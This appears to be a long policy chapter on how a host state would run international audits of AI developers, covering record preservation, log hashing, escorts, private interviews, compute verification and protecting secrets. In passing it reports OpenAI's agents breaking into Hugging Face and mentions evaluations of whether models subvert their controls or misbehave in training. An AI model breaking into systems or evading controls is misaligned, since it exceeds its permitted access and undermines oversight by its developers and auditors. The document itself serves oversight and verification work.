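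Short notice still helps with other kinds of evidence. A developer cannot move tens of thousands of chips overnight, and managers will find it harder to coach 40 engineers to give the same account in a day. A hasty deletion can also leave traces in backups, a cloud provider's bills or a colleague's mailbox, but an auditor would have to piece together from those traces what a preserved file could have shown directly.

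### Preservation orders and records kept in advance

Under New START, soon after the inspectors named a base, the host had to impose pre-inspection restrictions that stopped missiles and large vehicles from leaving. Inspectors could then check the missiles that were there when the restrictions began. A preservation order does the same for files, and the host body should send it before or with its acknowledgement.

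The timing matters because officials can take hours to give a company ordinary notice. The American chemical weapons law gives them six hours to notify a plant's owner, more than thirteen times as long as the two-terabyte transfer takes. An AI host body should therefore send a short preservation order first and the formal notice, with its legal detail, later in the morning. The head of the office would already have the legal power to issue the order.

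The order should name the systems and dates it covers and reach as few people as possible. The developer's counterpart and the engineers who can stop deletion need it, but most other staff can be told later. The order should also go directly to any cloud provider that stores the records, because the provider can copy them itself and usually has less reason to hide anything.

In May 2025 a federal court in New York gave OpenAI a broad order of this kind. The company had to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves, because publishers suing it for copyright infringement wanted the evidence. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises, and its duty to keep new logs under the order ended that September. The company was evidently able to suspend deletion on a very large service. But an order for an audit of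 safety tests should be narrower, and leave out customers' conversations unless the auditors' question concerns them.

Storage costs are another reason to keep the order narrow. Suppose a developer saves a two-terabyte copy of a model every hour during training and normally keeps only the latest few. An order to keep every copy would add 48 terabytes a day, or 480 over a ten-day audit. The technical lead could agree to one copy a day, which would reduce the total to 20 terabytes. The order should also have an end date, so that it expires even if nobody formally lifts it.

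An order cannot recover records that a developer deleted before receiving it. The agreement should therefore require developers to keep certain records whether or not they expect an audit. These could include logs of training runs, results of safety tests, records of who approved each release, and the amount of data leaving the systems that store model weights. A two-terabyte transfer would then show up in the totals even if the developer later denied it.

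The inspectorate also needs to know that nobody has rewritten these records. The developer can calculate a hash of each day's log, a short code computed from the file's contents, and send it to the host body and the inspectorate. Changing a single character of the log changes the hash. The hash reveals practically nothing about the log's contents, so the developer can share it without giving away secrets. With a common method, each hash takes up 32 bytes, so a year of daily hashes for one system takes up less than 12 kilobytes.

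Auditors can later recalculate the fingerprint from the developer's log and compare it with the one they received. If the two differ, someone has altered the log since then. If the developer cannot produce the log, the fingerprint at least proves that it existed. But a fingerprint cannot restore a missing file, reveal a false entry made on the first day, or cover a computer whose logs the developer never included.

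The host body could test the arrangement by freezing a small, randomly chosen set of records several times a year without announcing a visit. Most of these freezes would not be followed by an audit, so a developer that received one could not tell whether auditors were coming. Each freeze would also show how long it took for deletions to stop after the order. A rise from ten minutes to two hours would reveal a problem before a real notice arrived.

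## Running the audit at the developer's site

Auditors depend on the developer for almost everything they need on site: the rooms, the machines, the records and the people who understand them. The developer has to supply these and answer the auditors' questions about them. The host body has to make sure the developer does this on time, and decide on the spot whether an auditor's request falls within the agreement.

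### The briefing, the tour and the plan

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, an inspection begins with a briefing by the plant's staff. An hour is usually enough, according to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for firms that expect inspectors. The firm should bring a map, explain the basis of its declaration, and tell the team which staff and documents are available. Inspectors need the briefing because declarations don't explain how a plant works.

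An AI developer's engineers would explain which computing clusters trained the models, where the logs go, who approves a release, and what has changed since the last declaration. The host body's lead escort confirms the mandate and introduces everyone. Its technical lead compares the briefing with the declaration and raises any difference while the engineer who can explain it is still in the room.

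On a tour of a data centre, auditors can count racks and see the power and cooling equipment, but they learn much less from walking through an office. At an office, an engineer should instead show them the systems on a screen, starting with the scheduler that assigns jobs to chips and ending with the tool that staff use to release a model. The company provides the guide, and the escort makes sure the guide shows everything the mandate covers.

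The auditors then draft a plan of what they want to examine and when. In Britain, the inspectors, escorts and company discuss the plan and can change it at any time. But the annex leaves the choice of items to the inspectors, so the escorts and company can negotiate only timing and method. For example, a developer could move an interview from Tuesday to Thursday because the engineer is on shift, but it could not send a different engineer.

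### The facility agreement

A facility agreement settles many of these details before any notice arrives. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the initial inspection of a plant shows what its agreement has to cover. For plants that handle the second most dangerous class of chemicals, the state and the OPCW then have 90 days to conclude the agreement, unless both think it unnecessary.

For an AI developer, the agreement should name the buildings, the computer systems, the accounts and computing time that auditors can use, and the company staff who must be reachable. The host body and the inspectorate sign it. The company writes the technical annex and comments on the rest, but it should not have a veto.

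The main danger of listing the systems open to audit is that auditors will be limited to that list. A developer that moved its safety tests to a new platform could then truthfully tell auditors that the platform wasn't covered. The agreement should therefore describe its list as a minimum and let auditors ask for anything else within their mandate. The technical annex should expire after six months, or sooner if the developer opens a data centre or replaces its logging system.

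### Rooms, accounts, computing time and interpreters

The annex obliges the host state to provide or arrange working space, communications, transport, lodging, meals, medical care and interpreters, and the OPCW reimburses the cost. British companies give the inspectors a lockable room, which the inspectors seal whenever they leave it, including overnight. If a fire or a security alarm forces someone to enter, the company tells the lead escort immediately, at any hour. Ideally, the escorts work in a nearby room.

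AI auditors need a sealed room at the developer's site and accounts on the developer's systems. The developer should create the accounts before the team arrives, and the host's technical lead should log in with one the evening before to check that it works. Most systems record every search, so a developer that reads those records can see what the auditors suspect and prepare its staff accordingly. The developer can avoid this by copying the relevant files to a separate server in the sealed room, where only the auditors can see what they search for.

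The facility agreement has to fix when the auditors' computing time starts as well as how much they get. Using 100 chips for ten days takes 24,000 chip-hours, which would cost $72,000 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, a trivial amount for a frontier developer. A developer can therefore easily promise the time, but it can also easily delay it, and the time is worthless if the auditors' jobs are still queued when they go home.

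The host can supply interpreters for the briefing and the tour, but the inspectorate should bring its own for interviews, because an engineer may not speak freely through someone the state employs. Interpreters also need to learn the technical terms beforehand. One who has never worked in AI could easily translate "checkpoint", which means a saved copy of a model in training, as "border post".

Finally, the company has to free staff from other work to explain its systems to the auditors. Having two engineers for each important system would cover illness and shifts. The host's technical lead sits in on the explanations to judge whether the engineers have answered the auditors' questions.

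### Documents and system logs

Inspectors under the convention may examine any records they consider relevant. A developer should first give the auditors a catalogue of its record systems so they can choose which to examine. If the developer made 200 internal releases in a year, the auditors should pick the 20 they will study, because the developer would naturally offer its tidiest. The host body checks the catalogue against the preservation order to make sure no system has gone missing since the order was issued.

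A short visit can leave auditors too little time to read all the material. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They initially got two days at OpenAI's offices and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong.

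Reading 100,000 transcripts at two minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or 69 days for six auditors working eight hours a day. A host should therefore expect auditors to bring AI tools, and should approve them along with the rest of the auditors' equipment. The tools should not run on a model from the developer under audit, because it might be the model they are examining. The developer would have to supply isolated machines that can run another model without sending anything outside.

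### Watching a test and repeating it

Chemical inspectors are not allowed to operate a plant. To see a process running, they ask the plant's representative, who carries out the request as far as possible. AI auditors can likewise ask staff to run a safety test while they watch. This shows that the test exists and that the staff know how to run it, but the company still controls the settings.

Auditors get stronger evidence when they repeat a test themselves and can change the questions. Among other methods, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for private audits of frontier developers, recommends that auditors reproduce a sample of a company's internal evaluations and check that the model under test is the one the public uses. For these checks, the company loads the model and explains the settings. The host's technical lead watches while someone computes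 the hash of the model's weights, then compares it with the hash recorded at release.

The company and the auditors should agree in advance how closely their results have to match. If a model failed 12 questions out of 200 in the company's test and 18 in the auditors' repeat, chance could explain the gap. Without an agreed tolerance, the company would call the results the same and the auditors might report a discrepancy.

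### The escort's two duties

An escort has to both help the auditors and protect the site's interests. Under guidance from India's National Authority, escort officers must ensure that an inspection follows its mandate and the convention, and that the plant's confidential information stays protected. Britain's escorts have much the same instructions. They usually come as a team of two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down.

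An escort's duties to help the auditor and to protect private information conflict whenever a useful record also contains something private. For example, an auditor might ask for the messages that a safety team exchanged in the week before a release, and some of them might discuss an unannounced product. A good escort asks which fact the auditor is trying to establish, then has the company produce the messages about the release while the auditor watches the search, instead of handing over everything or refusing the request.

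Under the annex, escorts may accompany inspectors but must not delay or hinder them. An AI agreement should turn this rule into deadlines, perhaps two hours to provide an existing document and a day to set up a new account. A request not met by its deadline would count as delayed, whatever the excuse.

### How escorting became obstruction in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the IAEA sent inspectors to verify that it complied. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying uranium enrichment equipment away from a site. That September, another team found documents on nuclear weapons design, and Iraqi officials held the 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they refused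 to give the documents back.

In July 1992, Iraq refused to let inspectors into its agriculture ministry. They waited outside for 17 days, then left because of threats to their safety. Iraq later admitted a team whose composition it had negotiated, but by then it had had time to remove any evidence, and the inspectors found nothing. In September 1997, an Iraqi officer manhandled an inspector who was taking photographs from a UN helicopter. A few days later, inspectors waiting to enter another site filmed people burning documents and tipping ash into a river.

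Under a procedure agreed in 1996, inspectors at a site that Iraq called sensitive had to wait for a senior Iraqi official to escort them, and only a few of them could enter at first. The rule had a reasonable purpose, since every government has places it wants to protect. But Iraq decided which sites were sensitive, so it could delay an inspection by calling the site sensitive. An AI agreement that gives some systems special treatment should list those systems beforehand and limit how long auditors can be made to wait for access.

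Iraq also had grounds for distrust, given the reported American eavesdropping. Despite the obstruction, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. The obstruction also did not prove that Iraq was still hiding weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of its illegal weapons in 1991. A host that obstructs auditors can therefore do itself great harm even if it is innocent.

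Iraq is an extreme case because it was a defeated country that never freely accepted inspections. An AI developer's home state would have joined the audit agreement voluntarily, so any obstruction would probably be more mundane, such as accounts that don't work, engineers who are always travelling, or escorts who arrive late. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, and auditors can recognize deliberate obstruction only by seeing how often the problems occur and which questions they affect.

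### Interviews without managers or officials

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview anyone who works at a plant, but only with officials of the inspected state present. If the officials object to a question and the head of the inspection team insists on it, the team submits it to the state in writing. The inspectors may record any refusal in their report.

Having an official present at an interview may do little harm when the question is how many tonnes of a chemical a plant made. But AI auditors will often want to know whether managers pushed for a release before the safety team had finished its work, and few employees would discuss that in front of their employer or their government. METR has called on developers to permit private interviews, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

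OpenAI has accepted less than that in its terms for Apollo Research, another evaluator. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's staff, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story. OpenAI points out that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff. Even then, Apollo may not publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a summary quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

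A legal right to private interviews may not be enough to secure them. In November 2002 the Security Council gave new inspectors in Iraq the right to question people with no official present. By late January 2003 they had asked 11 people for interviews in Baghdad, and all 11 insisted on having an Iraqi official there or on meeting at the office of Iraq's monitoring directorate. They presumably feared what would happen if they met the inspectors alone and something leaked.

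A host body can reduce this fear by making it hard to tell who said what. The auditors would choose names from a full staff list, including people who have left, and the host body would invite them directly, without going through a manager. To hide which four engineers they really want to hear from, the auditors could interview 24 people for 45 minutes each. That takes 18 hours, or nine if two pairs of auditors work in parallel. The interviews should happen away from the company's offices, with the inspectorate's interpreter and, if the employee wants one, a lawyer whom the company doesn't pay.

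To protect state secrets during interviews, an escort can wait in the next room so that an employee who thinks an answer might be classified can step out and ask. The law should prohibit the company from punishing people for talking to the auditors or asking them afterwards what they discussed with the auditors. The auditors can still give the company a fair chance to respond by putting any factual claim to it later without naming the source.

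### The daily record

Every request should go into a log that the lead escort and the auditors' team leader both sign each evening. Each entry lists the time of the request, the item requested, the person responsible, the answer, and the time the auditors got access. If the company or the host refuses a request, it gives a reason and offers an alternative. The company may add comments but cannot remove an entry.

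Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a voluntary version of an on-site audit. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, can ask OpenAI for more access during its six-week visit, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

The log should group requests by subject, because a company can grant most requests on time and still leave auditors without the most important information. Suppose auditors make 50 requests in a ten-day audit, and the company grants 44 (88%) on time, delays four and refuses two. If five of those last six requests concerned the same failed safety test, the auditors would have learned very little about it. The head of the host body should review the log every evening, while there is still time to overrule a delay or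 refusal.

On the last day, the company closes the accounts, the auditors unseal their room, and both sides sign a list of everything the team is taking away.

### Four levels of assurance

How much of this a host needs depends on how certain the auditors must be. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their paper discusses private auditors but not host states, so the table's last column is an inference from the access each level requires.

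| Level | What the auditors get | What they still have to assume | What a host would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks with one system, mostly through the interface that customers' software uses, plus some internal documents | That the company's statements are true | A contact for questions and a check that the model is the right version |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to the models' internals, samples of logs, records of computing use, interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them | Escorts, sealed rooms, private interviews and preserved records |
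| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to all models, with authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | A permanent office at the developer and someone to settle disputes daily |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several separately chosen teams, short-notice inspections, tests that destroy sample chips | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Round-the-clock staff, its own hardware experts, legal protection for whistleblowers |

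Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

The January 2026 paper says that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, although elsewhere it calls AAL-3 at least "very difficult" and only AAL-4 infeasible. It estimates that with large investments soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. AAL-4 matters most here because it is the level intended for checking an agreement between the United States and China. An AAL-2 audit would do little to reassure a government that expects the other side to cheat, because it assumes that nobody is deceiving the auditors.

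An AAL-2 audit can still uncover negligence, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between a written policy and what staff do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) emphasises that physical access can also make up for some of the missing technology. A host body therefore has more to do in the early years, when auditors have to count chips by hand because the chips cannot yet securely report their location.

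Based on the earlier estimates, an AAL-2 audit lasting 60 working days, with six auditors in pairs, would occupy six of the host's staff throughout. An office of 18 people could host four such audits a year, one after another, but would have nobody left to escort a challenge inspection. At AAL-4, staffing three posts day and night at a single developer would take up nearly the whole office.

### Votkinsk and the embedded evaluators

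Auditors stationed permanently at a developer's site don't have to give notice of inspections, and they see decisions as the company makes them. The best-known example of resident inspectors is the thirty Americans who came to the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk in 1988. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but still allowed the factory to build the SS-25, whose first stage looked very similar. The Americans therefore checked every departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. They could have a few missile canisters opened each year, but they never had the right to enter the factory.

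The arrangement lasted because the question was narrow. Even so, in March 1990 the Soviets moved missiles out over American objections, before the two sides had agreed how to operate a new X-ray scanner at the gate. The inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, but American monitors stayed at the plant under the START treaty until December 2009.

A data centre's network connection is much like a factory gate, although not every model has to pass through it. Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the connection's bandwidth a promising method. A group of chips could have enough outside bandwidth to answer users' questions but too little to train a large model jointly with chips elsewhere. Inspectors could then monitor the connection without reading the developer's code, much as the Americans monitored the factory gate.

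By contrast, the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would observe the work from inside the companies. Anthropic described their access as comparable to an employee's, with the right to observe training and talk to staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same access.

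By mid-October, six METR employees had desks and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, CNA reported. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

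OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

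The evaluators get more access than outsiders usually do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give some of them source code, training data and saved copies of models. But Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the question an international audit would most likely address. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

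In all these cases the company is its own host. It approves the evaluators or at least chooses whom to invite, decides whether to grant their requests, and guards its secrets. Companies have discussed having their employees watch the evaluators work, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A host body would decide on access instead and supply escorts who don't work for the developer. The voluntary programmes are useful to a future host because they show what desks, devices and permissions evaluators need, and which of these cause disputes.

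Inspectors stationed permanently at a developer can grow too close to it. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, where this has sometimes happened. A review that David Beim led for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the financial crisis found the bank's own supervisors too deferential. An AI inspectorate could limit the problem by rotating its staff every two years and sending visitors who have never met the developer's staff. It might make sense to keep a small team at the largest data centres, where the questions concern machines, and send visiting teams to the offices.

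### Checking a declared training run

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model on 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, about the rating of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The developer reports 40% use, meaning that the chips achieved 40% of this maximum on average because they spent time waiting for data and for one another. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is:

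10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

If an agreement set a limit at 10²⁵, small errors would matter, because at 38% use the same run would come to 9.8 × 10²⁴ and fall below the limit. Auditors therefore have to check each number separately.

| Claim | Evidence that would contradict it | What the company supplies | What the host body supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | Serial numbers or invoices for 13,000 | Inventory, purchase and repair records, a guide | Entry to the data centre, escorts, customs records of imported chips |
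| 10¹⁵ operations a second | Code that uses 8-bit arithmetic, which can run twice as fast | Settings files and an engineer to explain them | A technical officer who can follow the explanation |
| 40% use | Training logs that show faster progress | The logs, read-only accounts, chips to repeat part of the run | The hashes it received during the run |
| 30 days | High electricity use for 45 days | Job scheduler records and the site's own meter readings | The electricity supplier's readings |
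| The account as a whole | Engineers who describe a different run | Time off for the staff whom auditors choose | Private rooms, invitations, protection from retaliation |

The training log is the best check on the total. Training a standard model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 8.64 trillion tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8.64 × 10¹²) operations, which again comes to 1.04 × 10²⁵. The log should then show about 3.3 million tokens a second. If it shows 4.6 million, the chips ran at about 55% utilization and the true total was about 1.43 × 10²⁵ operations.

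Electricity readings give a rougher answer, but auditors can get them from someone other than the developer. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the cluster draws 14 megawatts and uses about 10,000 megawatt-hours in 30 days. If the readings stayed at that level for 45 days, the cluster could have done 50% more operations. Auditors cannot reliably use power readings to tell 40% use from 50%, or training from answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to classify workloads by power use when a state is trying to deceive the inspectors, though temporary access to the code would help.

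Interviews are more useful when the auditors already have the other records. If the log shows that the run crashed for nine hours on the twelfth day, the auditors could separately ask the engineer on duty, the data centre's night manager and a researcher what happened. The electricity supplier's readings should also show a drop in power. If power stayed at 14 megawatts during the supposed crash, the chips were probably working on something not recorded in the log.

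The auditors can also repeat parts of the run. They choose a saved copy of the model at random, train it for ten minutes on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Ten repeats on all the chips would take 100 minutes, 0.23% of the original run, and cost about $50,000 at $3 a chip-hour. If one segment in ten were false, the auditors would have a 65% chance of catching at least one. Rounding differs slightly between runs, so the results will not match exactly, and the technical leads again need an agreed tolerance. Ideally the repeats would run in a data centre that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". On the developer's own machines, the host body has to help the auditors confirm that the equipment really is doing the calculation.

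Even a perfect match would verify only the run that the developer declared. That run used 7.2 million chip-hours, but 10,000 chips provide 87.6 million in a year, enough for the declared run and eleven more of the same size. Auditors could rule out such additional runs only if the developer kept a register of everything its chips did all year and the host body let auditors check entries from any month they chose.

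## Protecting secrets while answering the auditors' question

A register of everything a developer's chips did in a year would also show auditors when the company tries out new ideas, which customers rent its machines and how much work it does for the armed forces. The host body has to get the auditors an answer to their question without revealing this other information.

### Five kinds of secret

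A frontier developer's most valuable asset is usually its model weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. The theft harms the developer and may also harm anyone a criminal could attack with the model's help. Weights can take up two terabytes, far too much to memorise, so a thief has to take them out on a drive or send them over a network. The host can monitor both.

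A training method may fit on one page, and an auditor who understands it can remember it after leaving. The developer then loses some of its lead over rivals, and its country may too. Bag searches can't prevent this, so the host has to limit how many auditors see the method and rely on the confidentiality law that binds them.

Leaked customer data mainly hurts patients, clients and employees who never agreed to an audit. Leaks about state work hurt the host government, and they can come from routine records. In the War on the Rocks essay *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that someone who monitors chip use could learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and which sites do national security work. Security weaknesses are unusual because the auditors may discover and record them themselves. Attackers could use the auditors' notes until the company fixes the weaknesses.

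The number and location of a company's chips are less sensitive than what the chips compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, separates declarations of who owns computing clusters from declarations of how they use them. Only the second kind contains weights and algorithms. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk. A host can therefore be fairly open about buildings and chips and focus on protecting what the chips compute.

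### Managed access in the chemical weapons rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for managed access in challenge inspections, which let a host hide things if it tries to answer the inspectors' question another way. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, these inspections can take place at any facility in a member state, declared or undeclared. Inspectors may therefore arrive at a defence laboratory that has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

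The inspectors and the host negotiate how much of each place the team will see. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access" compatible with its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may protect national security, but it may not use that right to conceal a breach of the convention. It can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of a sample to whether the chemicals listed in the convention are present, which keeps the plant's other products secret. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector to part of the site.

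The host can also ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings, or rooms within a building, and show them only those. Random selection is likely to catch widespread cheating but may easily miss a single hidden item. Suppose a developer has 200 safety test reports and lets auditors pick 20. If ten of the reports are false, the auditors have a 66% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one is false, the chance is 10%.

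In return, a host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the suspicion by other means and to show that whatever it covered is unrelated to the suspected breach. It might, for example, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must begin with the least intrusive method they find acceptable, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The convention's Confidentiality Annex has the same legal force as its articles, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis* on the American government's convention website.

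A host can make a reasonable effort and still fail to answer the auditors' question, and it decides for itself whether to lift part of a cover. An AI agreement should therefore set a deadline for offering a substitute, as for other requests, and the daily log should show whether the substitute answered the question.

### Substitutes at an AI developer

An AI agreement should not simply copy the convention's list of protective measures. When a host logs off its computers, chemical inspectors can still examine the pipes, drums and waste water, but AI auditors would lose most of the evidence they came for. The table gives some substitutes that would leave auditors with more evidence.

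| Auditors' request | What could leak | Substitute | What the substitute fails to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the model's weights | A working copy of the model | Auditors check the weights' hash, run tests on the developer's machines and take away only the scores | That the model has no dangerous ability that the tests missed |
| Read the training code | Methods that rivals lack | One auditor reads randomly chosen files in the sealed room and takes no notes | That the unread files are harmless |
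| Search the training data | Personal records and licensed material | A program that both sides have read counts matches for agreed terms | That nobody reworded or encoded the forbidden material |
| Read customers' conversations | Private and business affairs | The host's staff remove names and identifying details from a random sample | That the sample includes rare cases, or that the missing details were irrelevant |
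| See every job the chips ran | Military and intelligence work | The state gives total chip-hours for secret jobs, and a cleared official vouches for their purpose | That the secret jobs did not include a banned training run |
| See a list of security weaknesses | A guide for attackers | Auditors choose some repaired weaknesses and watch staff try to exploit them | That no other weaknesses remain |

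Auditors can often combine substitutes. For example, after reading a sample of the training code, they can repeat part of the training run with it to show what reading alone cannot, that the developer used that code, at least for that part.

The substitute for secret jobs is the weakest because the auditors have to take the state's word for it. A cap on secret work would limit how much could be hidden. The declared run in the earlier example took about 8% of its data centre's yearly chip-hours, so a host that could withhold 10% of the hours could hide another run of the same size. A 4% cap would let it hide only about half a run. The cap should be a total number of chip-hours for the whole country, because 4% at each of ten such data centres would add up to almost five runs.

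A government that uses a lot of military AI might refuse such a cap. It could instead move the secret work to separate sites, which would need their own rules. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible among its best practices. Separating the work would be expensive for developers that already run commercial and military jobs on the same chips.

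### Devices that both sides can trust

Auditors may want to install equipment such as a power meter or a network tap (a device that copies data passing between machines). The host needs to know that the equipment will not transmit secrets or damage anything, and the auditors need to know that its output is accurate even though the host or the developer controls the building.

Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same published design for the devices, keep it as simple as possible and examine it together. The host could watch the devices being made, scan them and keep them off the internet. The auditors could buy parts from suppliers they trust and put each device in a case that shows whether anyone has opened it.

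Taking a device apart is the most thorough check, but nobody would then trust that device in an audit, so the host can dismantle a random sample and leave the rest for use. Suppose the auditors bring ten identical power meters, and the host picks three at random to dismantle and lets the auditors install the other seven. If the auditors had rigged five meters, the host would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one. If they had rigged only one, the chance would be 30%, so the host also has to make sure that a single rigged meter can do little harm. After the audit, the auditors can choose some of the installed meters and open them to look for tampering by the host.

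A used device may contain secrets in its memory, so the host will not want it to leave the country. The host and the auditors should agree beforehand which parts store data. They can then destroy those parts together, and the auditors can take the rest home for testing.

These checks are much harder for a computer chip than for a power meter. An examiner has to strip away the chip's layers, which can number up to 100, and scan each with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding this up by stripping many copies to different depths at once, which would be expensive. Even a perfect match between the chip and its published design would not reveal a weakness hidden in the design itself.

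### Information barriers

An information barrier examines something secret and reports only the answer to an agreed question. The idea comes from nuclear disarmament, where a warhead's radiation can reveal how the warhead works. In a project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway built a detector that could check a sealed container for weapons-grade plutonium and light a green or red lamp. The inspectors saw the lamp but not the measurements.

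An AI version would be a program that reads the developer's records or tests its model and reports only "yes" or "no". Each answer is one bit, so a thousand answers come to 125 bytes. That is less than a ten-billionth of the size of a two-terabyte model, so nobody could rebuild the weights from the answers.

A series of yes-or-no answers can still reveal a small secret, such as the size of a training run. If auditors may ask whether the run exceeded a limit, and may change the limit each time, ten questions are enough to narrow its size to one part in 1,024 of the possible range. The agreement should therefore fix both the limit and the number of questions.

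Belfield describes a test that reveals even less, telling the auditor only whether a chip is in use. The auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The test might expose cheating in a data centre that should be idle, but it would be little help in one that serves customers all day.

A bare "no" can also result from a software fault, and neither side can tell from the answer alone whether it did. Without details, the auditors cannot explain an accusation and the host cannot rebut it. The auditors should first repeat the test on another copy of the device. If the answer is the same, one auditor could see a limited set of intermediate results.

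A fixed program also catches only the tricks its writers foresaw. Human auditors can follow up an odd result with a new test, but they learn something secret at each step. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating auditors who volunteer for such work. They also consider AI agents, which could investigate flexibly and have their memory erased afterwards, but are unsure when agents will be reliable enough. The Hugging Face investigators' experience suggests that agents were not yet reliable enough in 2026.

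### Secure computing on the developer's machines

Some AI chips have a feature called confidential computing that lets two parties run a test without showing each other what they put into it. Both sides first read and approve the test program. The developer encrypts its model's weights and the auditors encrypt their questions, so only the approved program, running on a particular chip, can read them. The chip releases the agreed result with a digital signature that shows which program produced it. Because the developer never sees the questions, it cannot train its model to pass them.

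Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Everyone involved wanted the test to work, but in an international audit, the developer would have the chip in its own building for years and might have help from its government. An American auditor might have to trust a Huawei chip in China, and a Chinese auditor might have to trust an Nvidia chip in the United States.

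The security record so far would not reassure either of them. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own security technologies and those of its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

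Another option is a small, separate computing cluster that the auditors would supply and run, so they could trust the results. The host would control the room around it, limiting what left by cable, checking people on their way out and blocking radio signals with a metal enclosure. The developer's data could enter freely, but only a short answer could leave. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre for such work, together with special-purpose verification devices in ordinary data centres. The separate cluster suits a host body because much of the protection comes from guards and walls. A failure would be serious, however, since the developer's weights would be on foreign machines.

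To read the traffic between chips with network taps, auditors need the developer to leave it unencrypted or share the keys. Because encryption helps keep thieves out, an audit could make the developer easier to steal from. Baker and colleagues note that related devices might instead strengthen encryption between servers, but someone would have to design them for that.

### How ready the technology is

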